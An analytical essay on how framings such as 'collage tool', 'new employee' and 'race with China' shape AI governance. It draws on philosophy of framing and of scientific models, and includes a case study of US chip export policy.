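# Framings in AI governance analysis: how they differ from factual claims and when they help

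## What a framing is and how it differs from a factual claim

AI governance is the work of deciding which laws, institutions and company practices should shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. The people who do this work seldom reason from facts alone. They talk about AI as a race, a weapon, a consumer product or the new electricity, and each description draws attention to some features of the technology and away from others. A framing is a word, comparison, story or assumption that suggests a way of thinking about a subject by making some of its features stand out. A factual claim is a statement about the world that is true or false and that someone can check against evidence, at least in principle. People confuse the two mostly because a single sentence can contain both.

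In class actions over copyright, for example, plaintiffs call image generators such as Stable Diffusion and Midjourney "collage tools". Developers trained these programs on pictures that people had made. Some of the plaintiffs' critics say a better comparison is an "art inspector" who takes every possible measurement of a picture. Matthijs Maas describes the exchange in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a review of metaphors for AI. Someone who thinks of a collage will first ask whose pictures went into the output and whether the artists agreed, while someone who thinks of an inspector will first ask why anyone would need permission to measure a picture.

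The two sides also disagree about a fact. The plaintiffs say that a trained model stores compressed copies of the pictures, and their critics say that current models do not. The collage comparison depends on something like the plaintiffs' version. A factual claim that has to be at least roughly true for a framing to guide action well is a supporting claim.

### Selection, salience and perspective

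In *Framing*, the communication scholar Robert Entman (1993) complained that researchers across the social sciences used the word casually, and he proposed a definition based on selection and salience. Someone who frames a subject selects parts of it and makes them more salient, meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience. People do this to promote a view of what the problem is, what causes it, how to judge those responsible and what to do about it. Entman illustrates these four functions of a frame with American news during the cold war. Reporters picked out civil wars abroad as problems, traced them to communist rebels, condemned atheistic aggression and commended American support for the other side. A text need not perform all four functions, and one sentence can perform several.

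Entman's main example is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to imagine a disease likely to kill 600 people in the United States, and to choose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of those asked, 72 per cent chose the certain programme. Kahneman and Tversky then described the same two programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would. The share choosing the certain programme fell to 22 per cent.

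Because the two descriptions are arithmetically equivalent, no difference of fact can explain the swing. Framings of AI are rarely equivalent in this way. "Weapon" and "product" pick out different facts, and each usually brings in some claims of its own. Entman also cautions that salience depends on the reader as well as the text. Readers can notice an obscurely placed idea that fits their beliefs and overlook a heavily stressed one that does not. Finding a frame in a document is therefore not evidence that it influenced anyone, a caution that applies to much commentary on AI metaphors.

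Entman mostly studies texts, while the philosopher Elisabeth Camp (2019), in *Perspectives and Frames in Pursuit of Ultimate Understanding*, describes what happens in a person who adopts a frame. She uses "framing devices" for expressions, such as metaphors, slurs, slogans and pointed details, that convey information and also suggest an intuitive way of thinking about their subject. A framing device expresses a perspective, a standing disposition to notice, explain and respond to things in a certain way. The perspective produces what Camp calls characterizations, the rich and mostly unspoken pictures that people have of particular subjects. Stereotypes are a familiar example.

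A feature can matter in a characterization in two ways. It is prominent if people notice it early and recall it quickly, either because it stands out from its background or because it helps them sort things, as the shape of a snake's pupils does for someone worried about venom. It is central if people use it to explain many other features. In Camp's example, Donald Trump's hair can be highly prominent to a person who thinks it explains nothing. Arguments about AI are often about centrality, even when they look like disputes over which risk gets the headlines. Two analysts can both keep in mind that companies sell AI systems for profit, while only one thinks this explains how the companies treat safety.

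Camp argues that a perspective is a tool for thinking rather than a thought. It has no content of its own, so agreeing with a sentence is not enough to acquire one. She compares it to the drawing that looks like either an old woman or a young one. Someone can learn that the young woman's necklace is the old woman's mouth and still see only one of the figures. Conversely, people can keep seeing a subject through a characterization they have considered and rejected.

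### Four kinds of framing device

Camp's later paper *Imaginative Frames for Scientific Inquiry* (2020) separates several devices that other philosophers had lumped together as "models" or "fictions".

A telling fact is a true statement that the speaker treats as the key to the whole subject. A nasty everyday example is "Obama's middle name is Hussein. I'm just saying." A respectable one from anthropology involves two rival accounts of early tool use, which agree that men hunted and women gathered. One focuses on hunting and stone tools, the other on pregnancy, nursing and the usefulness of sticks for digging and carrying, and they give different histories of human intelligence. "It only predicts the next word" is a telling fact about language models. It is a more or less true description of how the models produce text, and the speaker usually wants the hearer to conclude that the models'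 abilities are shallow.

A just-so story starts from a falsehood. For example, someone might say that Trump acts as if Harvard had rejected him and he had been compensating ever since. The hearer pretends that this happened, works out what else would be true of him, then drops the pretence and keeps the conclusions that fit the real Trump. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell did something similar when he imagined a tiny being sorting fast molecules from slow ones to show that the second law of thermodynamics holds only statistically.

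Metaphor does not involve that kind of pretence. When Romeo calls Juliet the sun, he is not asking anyone to imagine that she gives off light. His hearer looks for features of Juliet that correspond to striking features of the sun, and finds that her beauty corresponds to its brightness. An analogy also matches features across two subjects, but the matches must be consistent with each other, and a known, relevant mismatch counts against the whole analogy. In Niels Bohr's model of the atom as a small solar system, electrical attraction corresponds to gravity, and it doesn't matter that electrons are not the colour of planets. The matches in a metaphor can be much looser. When Othello calls Desdemona "false as water", he suggests that she is unstable, reflective and possibly poisonous, but these features do not form a system.

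The same words can serve as more than one kind of framing device. Camp shows that "Jane is a nurse", said of someone who is not one, can invite the hearer to pretend that Jane holds the job, and so to notice that she really does monitor patients and hand out medicine. It can also be a metaphor for the way she looks after her friends. The difference matters in a policy argument because each device is open to a different objection. Someone who models a proposed AI agency on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, is making an analogy and has to address the relevant differences between AI and nuclear material. Calling AI an alien commits the speaker to much less, so listing ways in which software differs from extraterrestrials does not undermine the point.

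Whether a framing is literally true therefore doesn't settle whether it is useful. Camp argues that leaving something out is not the same as saying something false, since every description leaves things out. A speaker can therefore mislead with only true statements, by choosing the ones from which hearers will draw a bad inference. A framing can also be apt even if it is literally false. Camp considers a framing apt if it sorts things by real distinctions, and so helps people absorb new information, predict accurately and act effectively. Philosophers dispute how far a falsehood can add to understanding by itself, but even those who doubt it can accept that Bohr's planetary model of the atom helped physicists make progress.

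### What a denial leaves standing

A speaker can use a single sentence about AI to assert a fact, direct attention and recommend a response. For example, someone who says "AI systems are products" asserts that companies make these systems and supply them to customers, and directs attention to the point of sale, defects and injured consumers. A regulator who says it also recommends that existing product safety law cover AI.

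An opponent could dispute the fact by pointing out that many AI systems never reach a customer because their developers use them in-house. This correction is fair, but it changes little, because the regulator will ask how to extend product law to systems that nobody sells, and the discussion will still be about defects and injuries. The opponent could instead accept the fact and object to what the policy focuses on. Maas's review for the Institute for Law & AI raises two objections of this kind. A product safety approach can miss risks that arise during development, and it can miss damage to fundamental rights that does not look like harm to a consumer. Neither objection disputes anything in the sentence, but both threaten the policy far more than the factual correction does.

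Entman also distinguishes frames from facts when he criticises journalists for trying to balance a story by scattering opposing facts through it. Readers keep the dominant frame and learn only a few exceptions to it. He thinks it would help to offer a second interpretation that an inattentive reader can pick up as easily as the first. When a frame relies on a telling fact, critics may have no other option, since the fact is true and denying it only makes them look foolish.

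### Finding the supporting claims

If refuting just any fact is not enough to challenge a framing, it helps to know which facts the framing rests on. Camp's work suggests a test, though she did not design it for policy. She roughly measures how central a feature is to someone's thinking by its mutability, which is how much the person's overall view of the subject would change if they stopped attributing that feature to it.

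To find which factual claims a framing depends on, an analyst can first list the claims that someone who uses it seems to accept, in plain words and without the framing's own vocabulary. The list should include claims about the remedy, which people tend to leave unspoken. The analyst can then suppose each claim false in turn, keeping the others fixed, and check whether the recommended response still makes sense. The response depends only on the claims without which it no longer makes sense.

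For "collage tool", the list might contain three claims: developers trained the program on pictures by human artists, the trained model contains compressed copies of those pictures, and its output recombines pieces of them. Without the second claim, the argument that the model itself is an infringing copy loses its support. An artist could still object that a company used her work without paying, but she would need a different argument, and the word "collage" would not help her make it. The lawsuit also depends on the first claim, but that claim is equally true under the "art inspector" framing, so proving it gives no reason to prefer one framing to the other.

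The test's weakness is that whether someone changes their view depends on their psychology, and a person may keep a recommendation after losing every reason for it. The version useful for policy asks what ought to change in someone's view, which requires judging the argument rather than observing their reactions. Still, the test qualifies Maas's remark that a metaphor in some sense cannot be "wrong", only more or less suitable for a purpose. That may be true of the metaphor, but the claim about compressed copies can be wrong, and engineers can investigate it.

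### Perspectives as agendas

In *What's in a perspective?* (2024), the philosopher Ege Yumuşak offers a rival to Camp's account. She calls Camp's the "filter view" because, on her reading, it treats a perspective as a bundle of habits for organising information. She thinks this describes an individual's outlook well but doesn't explain why some outlooks clash. Her example is a feminist actress, Jen, and a serial harasser. Both watch closely how colleagues treat women at work, notice shifts in what people will tolerate, and can recognise harassment. Their filters overlap a great deal, but their perspectives are opposed. Two feminists who disagree about whether men or capitalism are the root of the problem may share few habits of attention, yet people still count them as allies.

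Yumuşak proposes that a social perspective, the kind that people share and fight over, is an agenda, or a set of questions that structure inquiry. Jen asks how to stop gendered oppression, while the harasser asks how to undermine the means of redress. In a real case that Yumuşak takes from the political theorist Iris Marion Young, women accused the US senator Robert Packwood of harassment, and nearly all the women in Congress, from both parties, demanded hearings. They did not agree on whether he was guilty, but they agreed that the Senate had to find out.

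One can defend Camp here. She never claimed that perspectives have sharp boundaries, and she thinks it is often more accurate to say that they overlap than that they are the same. Yumuşak herself allows that a defender could add "is disposed to pursue this question" to the bundle. She also acknowledges that it is hard to decide how broadly to state the question, since the opponents do share one that is worded broadly enough ("how should Congress handle accusations?"). Yumuşak's view also implies that someone with no live questions about a subject has no social perspective on it, which is awkward for anyone who wants to study slogans, since people often use a slogan to shut questions down.

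The agenda view has one large practical advantage for governance, because questions are easier to observe than habits of attention. A commission, for example, publishes terms of reference that set out what it will examine. Two analysts may watch the same figures on AI investment, one asking how their country can get ahead and the other how every country could slow down. A list of what each of them notices would not show this disagreement.

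The field of AI strategy, which looks for actions that would make the arrival of powerful AI go better, already uses frames in roughly this sense. An analytic frame in this field guides what a researcher tries to find out, which goals and roles they adopt, and what they ignore. Common frames include drawing up a plan for each important actor, listing the actions open to governments and companies, setting intermediate goals, modelling threats, describing "theories of victory", developing particular policies, spreading helpful ideas, forecasting, assuming that powerful AI arrives in a world much like today's, and looking for the situations where effort makes the most difference. Few of these ten include a claim about AI that could be false, and they differ in where the work begins. A researcher who models threats starts from a catastrophe and looks for points where someone could have interrupted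 it. A researcher who works from a theory of victory starts from a future that went well and asks what had to be true for it to happen. The two will probably give a minister different recommendations even if they have identical beliefs about the technology.

### From a framing to a set of priorities

A framing usually shapes priorities through four choices: which question to ask, which actors to consider, what counts as success, and which options to compare. For example, the US military used the word "cyberspace" early on to present the internet as a domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and space, according to The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*, which summarises Maas's argument. Maas contends that this helped to justify the military's role in cybersecurity and the creation of US Cyber Command.

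The steps by which a framing shapes policy have to be partly reconstructed. If the internet is seen as a domain of conflict, the natural question is how to defend it. Armed forces and foreign adversaries become the obvious actors, while software firms and their customers get less attention. Success means deterring or defeating an attacker, though under another framing it might mean fewer flaws in ordinary programs. By the time people compare options, they are choosing between ways to organise a military command, and they may never consider a rule making software companies pay for their mistakes.

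Separate evidence supports the later links. On actors, Maas reports an argument that likening software code to legal text drew more legal scholars into studying code's effects on society. On measures of success, he points out that the definition of "AI" determines which statistics analysts collect, and therefore which country they judge to be "ahead". On options, Entman describes how American news coverage before the Gulf War offered two remedies for Iraq's aggression: war soon, or sanctions now with war probably later. The coverage left out negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait because journalists did not think such proposals newsworthy. The proposals therefore won few supporters, and without that support politicians felt no pressure to consider them.

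Maas's own review is the broadest survey of AI analogies. It collects 55 and sorts them by what they concern: what AI is (a brain, an alien, a black box), how it works (an agent, "autocomplete on steroids"), how people relate to it (a tool, a slave, "mind children"), what it is for (a weapon, an adviser, a strategic asset) and what side effects it has (a pollutant, a driver of catastrophic risk). Not all of these are analogies in Camp's sense. "Software" and "field of science" are literal descriptions and work more like telling facts.

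Maas then names five stages at which such terms affect policy. They influence what inventors and investors pursue, how academics study the results, which issues reach the regulatory agenda, how policymakers handle those issues, and how legislators and courts apply the law. For the first stage, he cites the Soviet Union in the 1950s, where official philosophers rejected comparing man to machine. Soviet scientists came to treat computers as "tools to think with", and research moved away from machines that might think for themselves.

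The evidence behind the scheme is uneven. Most of it consists of historical cases in which a metaphor and a policy appeared together, and it is hard to tell how much the metaphor influenced the policy. The Soviet rejection came out of a campaign against American ideas that also targeted genetics and linguistics, so politics may have shaped both the language and the research. Vivid language also fails sometimes. Campaigners who stressed gruesome injuries helped to win bans on blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines, but achieved much less with the term "killer robots". The one controlled experiment that Maas describes, from 2011, found a real but modest effect. Most people favoured law-and-order responses whether they read about crime as a "beast" or a "virus", but those who read about a "virus" gave more weight to public-health measures.

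Comparisons may have the most direct force in court, because judges often have to fit new things into old categories. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act protects websites from liability for illegal content that other people created, but does not protect those who helped to create it. The Regulatory Review explains that a chatbot's maker is probably immune if judges liken the chatbot to a search engine, but can be liable for what it produces if they liken it to an author of content. Even then, the comparison depends on how much of a given answer the chatbot composed and how much it merely passed on, which a court can investigate.

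## Whether a framing can be useful without being literally true

People use many framings of AI that they know are not literally true because they think the framings help. For example, a judge can liken a chatbot to an author without believing that it is one. Philosophers of science have long argued about a similar question concerning models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* explains that a scientific model represents a selected part of the world, such as a gas or an open economy. Scientists often build models on assumptions they know to be false.

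*Mirrors Without Warnings*, by the philosophers Roman Frigg and James Nguyen, presents the puzzle as three claims that cannot all be true. The first is veritism, the view that a claim must be true to be acceptable to someone who wants to know or understand something. The second is that people should take the claims of science literally. The third is that much of science is literally false but still acceptable. Someone could deny the third claim by predicting that scientists will eventually replace their false models with true ones, but scientists show little sign of doing so, and the prediction would not explain why the current models work. The remaining options are that truth is not required for understanding or that people have misjudged what the false parts of a model are for.

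### The ideal gas

The usual example of a framing that is useful without being literally true is the ideal gas law, PV = NkT, where P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, N the number of molecules, T the temperature above absolute zero and k Boltzmann's constant. To derive the law, physicists can assume that the molecules do not interact, so each has the whole container to move in. The partition function Z, which adds up the states open to the gas, therefore grows with volume as V^N. Pressure equals kT times the rate at which the logarithm of Z rises with volume. That rate is N/V, so P = NkT/V.

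Real molecules do interact. If physicists drop the false assumption, they get a longer formula, the virial equation:

PV/NkT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + D/V³ + …

B corrects for interactions between pairs of molecules, C for interactions among triplets, and so on. At low density and high temperature, the corrections almost vanish, leaving the ideal gas law.

Rough figures for carbon dioxide at room temperature show where the ideal gas law stops working. If V is the volume of one mole, a standard quantity of gas, B is about −120 cubic centimetres. At atmospheric pressure a mole fills about 24,000 cubic centimetres, so B/V is −0.005 and the law is wrong by about half a per cent. When the same gas is compressed to 1,200 cubic centimetres, B/V is −0.1 and the law overstates the pressure by about a tenth. With enough further compression the gas turns to liquid, which could not happen if its molecules did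 not interact.

### Elgin's felicitous falsehoods

The philosopher Catherine Elgin takes the first option in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* (2022) and gives up veritism. She defines a felicitous falsehood as a representation whose inaccuracy aids understanding. It does this through exemplification, as a paint sample does. The sample has a size, a shape and a price, but it refers only to its colour, and the customer knows to ignore the rest. The ideal gas law exemplifies a relation between pressure, volume and temperature that real gases share closely enough under the right conditions. Other inferences from the law are valid but pointless, such as Elgin's example that the thing in question is not a giraffe.

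Many philosophers would accept that scientists may leave out details that make no difference, but Elgin argues that they ought to. When a stream of water breaks into drops, physicists can treat the water near the breaking point as a vertical line and ignore gravity. If someone could instead solve the full equations for every tap and every liquid, the solutions would differ in detail, and a reader could easily miss that different liquids have the same shape at the moment they break. Similarly, one pair of equations describes how the numbers of predators and prey rise and fall together. It fits starfish and molluscs, and Elgin thinks it also fits predatory lenders and their borrowers. An accurate account of how each species breeds would hide the resemblance.

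Elgin objects to the suggestion that scientists could always use the virial equation and ignore the terms they don't need. She draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who observed that speakers should not give more information than the purpose requires, because hearers assume that whatever a speaker mentions is relevant. She thinks this holds for private thought as well as conversation.

Her account applies to framings. Suppose a hospital buys an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks using the hospital's own accounts and files, and a manager tells colleagues to treat it as a new employee. This is literally false, but the comparison exemplifies a feature the agent shares with a new employee. Both can act in the hospital's name before anyone there knows how reliable they are. A technical explanation of neural networks would be more accurate but would probably obscure this point.

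Elgin also holds that a model good for one purpose can be bad for another. Physicists model an atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid for some problems and as a rigid shell for others, although it can't be both. Likewise, the hospital's lawyers could treat the agent as a product while the ward managers treat it as a member of staff, and the two groups would contradict each other only if they meant these descriptions literally.

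### Three replies

Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, argue that the false parts of a model bring only convenience. Their test has three steps. They first ask what the falsehood does, and usually find that it makes a calculation easier or a feature more salient. Next they remove the falsehood or replace it with an approximate truth, and check whether a more laborious argument reaches the same insight. Finally they ask which parts of the model produced the insight, and find that only those approximating the accurate version did. For example, the ideal gas model ignores interactions between molecules. The virial equation shows that these interactions do not matter at low density, because the terms that correct for them shrink as volume grows. If the terms did not shrink, the ideal gas model would be wrong to ignore the interactions.

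They anticipate the objection that salience itself helps people understand. They answer that ignorance and bias can also make things salient, and that making an error salient often increases the harm it does. They also imagine people who can understand that Einstein's IQ has no effect on gases only if they believe that gas particles are a community that has banished Einstein. The belief leads these people to a truth, but nobody would count it as a contribution to physics.

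In the hospital example, the manager could drop the comparison to a new employee and give her colleagues a list of instructions instead: limit which records the agent can open, name a supervisor, and check its work. If the list gives them everything the comparison did, then the comparison only saved time. I think that still matters, since people who make policy are usually short of time and attention.

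Le Bihan (2019), in *Partial truth versus felicitous falsehoods*, offers a friendlier reading of Elgin. Le Bihan agrees that falsehoods can be felicitous, because they make it easier for a model to exemplify something. But she thinks they are valuable as instruments, because they give people access to the partial truths in the model. The model's value as a source of knowledge ultimately depends on those truths. On this view, the manager should be able to say which part of "new employee" is accurate. If the agent can't open any records or act without approval, the phrase may still be memorable, but it no longer has an accurate part.

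Frigg and Nguyen keep veritism but reject literal reading. Their example is a world map that shows Chicago and London about 40 centimetres apart. The map is not false, because a reader who applies its scale of one millimetre to ten miles gets the correct distance of about 4,000 miles. They call such a rule a key. In their account, a model refers to a target and exemplifies certain features. A key links those features to others, which may be quite different, and the user attributes at least one of the linked features to the target. With the right key, a biological model that assumes an infinite population is accurate, because the key translates "infinite" into "large enough for chance effects to be negligible".

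A framing would also need a key. In the key for "new employee", "is on probation" might mean "has not yet shown that it is reliable", while "will be embarrassed by a reprimand" might have no translation. Two colleagues who accept the phrase but use different keys agree on little.

In *Abandoning Veritism*, Potochnik argues that scientists value more than truth, since they keep using the ideal gas law when more accurate equations are available. She also thinks a false assumption can be informative in itself. When biologists use game theory to explain cooperation, they assume that strategies spread in proportion to their success. This misdescribes inheritance, but readers can learn from it that the real system of inheritance does not disrupt the pattern.

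Sullivan and Khalifa have the better argument about the gas, because the longer derivation also shows when the simple law will fail. Elgin and Potochnik are more convincing about patterns that recur across very different subjects, which a series of accurate accounts can hide. The disagreement matters less for policy than it might seem because both camps, as Potochnik observes, require some accuracy. She distinguishes the false assumption from the whole representation built on it, which she says should still be approximately true. So neither position justifies a framing that rests on false supporting claims.

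### From models to policy

The economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of housing segregation is closer to policy than a model of a gas is. It places two types of actor on a grid. An actor moves to the nearest empty square if fewer than 30 per cent of its neighbours are of its own type. After enough moves the grid is segregated, although no actor needs a segregated neighbourhood to stay where it is.

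Everyone in Schelling's model can move freely, but not everyone could in the cities he had in mind. Baltimore, for example, once had laws that prohibited integration. Sullivan and Khalifa explain that later researchers replaced the model's uniform preference with survey data on what residents wanted, and found that such preferences do contribute to segregation in American cities. If researchers had instead found that racist institutions and prejudice caused all segregation, the model would not have identified an actual cause. An official who treated the model as a full account of segregation in Baltimore would have studied residents' preferences and overlooked the laws.

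Researchers could check Schelling's model because it made a definite claim about what causes what, which few policy framings do. "Treat it as a new employee" does not predict how many errors the agent will make, so no error count would refute it. Policymakers also tend to make a large decision once, and they rarely find out what would have happened under another framing. This makes the limits of a policy framing harder to discover than those of the ideal gas law, which a physicist can test quickly with a pressure gauge.

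Scientists, like advocates, often leave their idealizations unstated. Frigg and Nguyen compare models to the wing mirrors of cars, which make other vehicles look further away than they are. Manufacturers often engrave a warning on the mirror, but models rarely come with one, and students learn how to interpret them on the job. The more important difference between scientific models and framings of AI is therefore their audience. Physicists share a training, while a phrase about AI may pass from an analyst to a minister, a reporter and the public, most of whom will never have learned how its author meant it.

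A good reason for ignoring details in one case may not hold in another. Economists treat car buyers as perfectly rational because individual quirks cancel out across a large market. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, so their quirks may not cancel out.

### Three considerations out of ten

A calculation with invented numbers shows how a false framing can still be worth using. Suppose the hospital manager has ten considerations to weigh before she lets the agent book appointments, and has time to examine three. She gets those three right and has an even chance of getting each of the others wrong. Three of the ten considerations are serious, and a mistake on any of them costs £20,000. A mistake on any of the seven minor ones costs £2,000.

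| What the manager examines | Expected cost of error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | £37,000 |
| Three considerations picked at random | £25,900 |
| The three serious ones | £7,000 |
| Two serious ones and one minor one | £16,000 |
| Three minor ones | £34,000 |

The "new employee" framing leads her to ask which records the agent can open, who supervises it and who checks its work. If these are the serious considerations, the framing cuts her expected cost from £25,900 to £7,000, even though it is false. But the serious considerations may instead be whether the supplier can change the system overnight, whether one fault will appear in every clinic at once, and where the patients' data go. New employees raise none of these problems, so the framing would leave her with an expected cost of £34,000, which is higher than if she chose at random.

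She may also take the framing literally. Suppose she corrects the agent once, assumes it will remember as a person would, and so makes a further mistake costing £40,000. If the probability of this is q, the expected cost in the favourable case is £7,000 plus £40,000 times q. The framing is still better than a random choice if q is below about 47 per cent. If a true description, such as "software from an outside supplier", would lead her to two of the serious considerations and one minor one, the framing is better than that description only if q is below 22.5 per cent.

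The worst case is that the framing also leads her to believe that what it leaves out is unimportant. Say her chance of error on the seven unexamined considerations rises from 50 to 90 per cent. If the framing includes the three serious considerations, her expected cost is still only £12,600. If it includes three minor ones instead, her expected cost is £61,200, far more than if she had examined nothing. In that second case, her mistake is like wrongly treating molecular interactions as irrelevant.

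The calculation makes the favorable assumption that the considerations have already been sorted into serious and minor. A real manager would have to guess which were which, and the framing she already had would probably influence her guess.

### Discovery, communication, coordination and persuasion

Whether a false framing is useful also depends on its purpose. When the purpose is discovery, the framing can help most where it doesn't match the facts. Biologists predict the genetic make-up of a population by imagining that it is infinite, mates at random and undergoes no natural selection. If 60 per cent of the copies of a gene are of one type and 40 per cent are of another, the model predicts that 48 per cent of individuals will carry one of each. If far fewer do, biologists have a reason to look for migration, selection or non-random mating. Wimsatt, in *False Models as Means to Truer Theories*,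 notes that even the best theories contain idealizations or other false assumptions. An investigator can use the "new employee" framing in this way by listing everything about the AI agent that does not fit it, much as analysts explore scenarios they don't believe. She is unlikely to deceive anyone, because she is looking for the mismatches.

A framing succeeds as communication if hearers quickly arrive at true beliefs they can use. Sullivan and Khalifa distinguish this from understanding the subject itself. They call a model legible if people can easily grasp what it means, and point out that plenty of crackpot models are legible. Everyone may therefore find a framing clear but learn nothing about AI from it. The speaker can check whether they have learned anything by asking what they now expect the system to do.

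To coordinate, people must act on the same framing, but they don't have to believe it. Law has many examples. In eighteenth-century England, stealing goods worth 40 shillings or more carried the death penalty. *The Truth And Nothing But The Truth?* (2010), a paper on fictions in legal reasoning, describes how judges regularly undervalued stolen goods to spare defendants' lives. This worked because the courts accepted valuations they knew were false.

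According to the encyclopedia entry *Constitutional Fictions*, the legal theorist Lon Fuller compared legal fictions to working assumptions in physics. He saw them as scaffolding that lawyers put up with no intent to deceive and should remove once it has done its job. Petroski (2013), in *Legal fictions and the limits of legal language*, adds that Fuller thought many specialised languages contain something similar. Lawyers share an understanding of how to interpret their fictions, as physicists do with their assumptions. A hospital whose departments all treat an AI agent as a new employee will also find it easier to divide up the work, but every department will tend to overlook the supplier.

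Persuasion is different because it can succeed completely while leaving people with false beliefs. A speaker may choose a framing because the audience will take it literally. The honesty objection is that such a speaker gets people's agreement by exploiting their mistake, which is wrong even if the policy is good. Such speakers often feel that they have done nothing wrong. *It's not literally true, but you get the gist* (Langdon, Helgason and colleagues, 2024) discusses how a nuanced view of truth encourages people to condone and spread misinformation. According to IEDP's *The spreading of nuanced truth*, people may think it acceptable to support a true gist with false evidence, but unethical to pass on a gist they believe is false.

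Framings also make this kind of persuasion less risky for the speaker. Reboul observes in *Truthfully Misleading* that, other things being equal, a speaker who commits more strongly to a claim persuades more easily but damages their reputation more if the audience detects a deception. A speaker who calls an AI agent a new employee can let the audience conclude that it learns from its mistakes as people do, and later say that "employee" was only a figure of speech. They would not have that defense if they had asserted the conclusion directly.

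The objection applies only to a speaker who needs the audience to misunderstand. It does not rule out all framing, which would leave advocates with nothing to say, since every description selects some facts over others. The manager could tell her board that the agent does not learn from a reprimand and that the supplier may change it without notice. If the board would still approve her plan, the comparison did not deceive them into it. If she would rather not tell them, she probably suspects that they would change their minds.

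## The race with China

American politicians and technology executives often describe AI development as a race between the United States and China. In a race, the runners head for the same finish line, only one wins, and anything that slows a runner is a handicap. This framing draws more attention to speed and relative position than to dangers that both countries would face together, because nothing in a race corresponds to those dangers.

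### From a Chinese plan to an American one

In 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which set the goal of China becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article based on research by critics of the framing, traces American fears of losing to this plan. Executives soon used these fears to argue against regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told senators that if they restricted technologies such as facial recognition, American firms would fall behind Chinese ones. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) examined the dangers of both talk of a race and an actual race, including cutting corners on safety and a higher risk of conflict. They accepted that the talk partly reflected real changes in strategy.

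In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, a US government advisory body led by former Google head Eric Schmidt, warned that the country was not prepared for China's progress. It recommended more federal research money, a five-fold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and to that equipment. Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission, was among the officials behind the controls.

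OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later, and senior officials began to worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Transformer describes three ideas that spread among them: AGI would come soon, its arrival would be sudden, and whoever built it first would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate every rival.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said R1 showed that the race was close and that Trump had been right to revoke the order. In July the administration published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, and declared in the plan's opening that the country is in a race for "global dominance" in AI.

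### One framing, two chip policies

Officials have used the race to justify both keeping American chips away from China and selling them as widely as possible. These officials disagree about what would count as winning.

Many of Biden's officials put the finish line of the race at AGI. Companies need huge numbers of advanced chips to train the most capable models, so a government slows a rival by withholding them. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has argued for a version of this policy in which allied democracies develop AI quickly and keep key chips from their adversaries.

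Several of Trump's officials doubt that AGI is close. For Sacks, winning the race means that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". On this view, every chip Washington withholds leaves a customer for a Chinese supplier, and it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. The chipmaker Nvidia, which would earn more if Washington withheld fewer chips, agrees.

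Two people can agree that America is in a race with China and must win it, yet give a minister opposite advice. The policy of denial depends on there being a finish line that China could reach first. The policy of diffusion works without a finish line, but only if customers who start with American chips keep using them.

The administration is now pursuing both policies. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department acted to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Exporters need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the company is based in the United States. That week Trump suggested that Nvidia might sell China its Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

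Companies have also used the race to argue against regulation. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that a state bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's submission on the AI Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times and cites the race as a reason to loosen copyright limits on training data. Transformer emphasizes these commercial motives, which are a good reason to check the supporting claims but don't show that the claims are false.

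The argument for racing holds only if both states are seeking AGI, the race has a finish line, the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, and safety rules would make the leader lose its lead.

### What China is trying to build

The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national plan for AI, aims to spread AI through industry to boost growth and cope with an ageing population. It does not mention AGI or superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks). In the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, the government says only that it will "explore development paths" for general AI. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests wide use more than a single breakthrough.

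Published plans are weak evidence about secret ones, because a government that wanted to surprise its rival would not announce its programme. But it would still have to gather chips, and Transformer reports no concerted effort by Beijing to centralise computing power. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) conclude in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

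Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. In 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Opponents of a ban on superintelligence cite his roadmap as proof that China would not wait. The roadmap shows one company's intentions, and American companies have spent far more, but it makes it hard to argue that nobody in China is trying to build superintelligence.

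One can also defend the race framing without claiming that Beijing has an AGI programme. Even if Chinese officials want only efficient factories, better weapons and better hacking tools, they would still need the most capable models they could get. A model that is good at finding flaws in software has military value whatever its maker intended, and a government can change its mind about AGI much faster than it can build data centres. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A defender can add that wrongly assuming there is no rival is a worse mistake than racing alone, because a country may never recover from the first, while the second wastes money.

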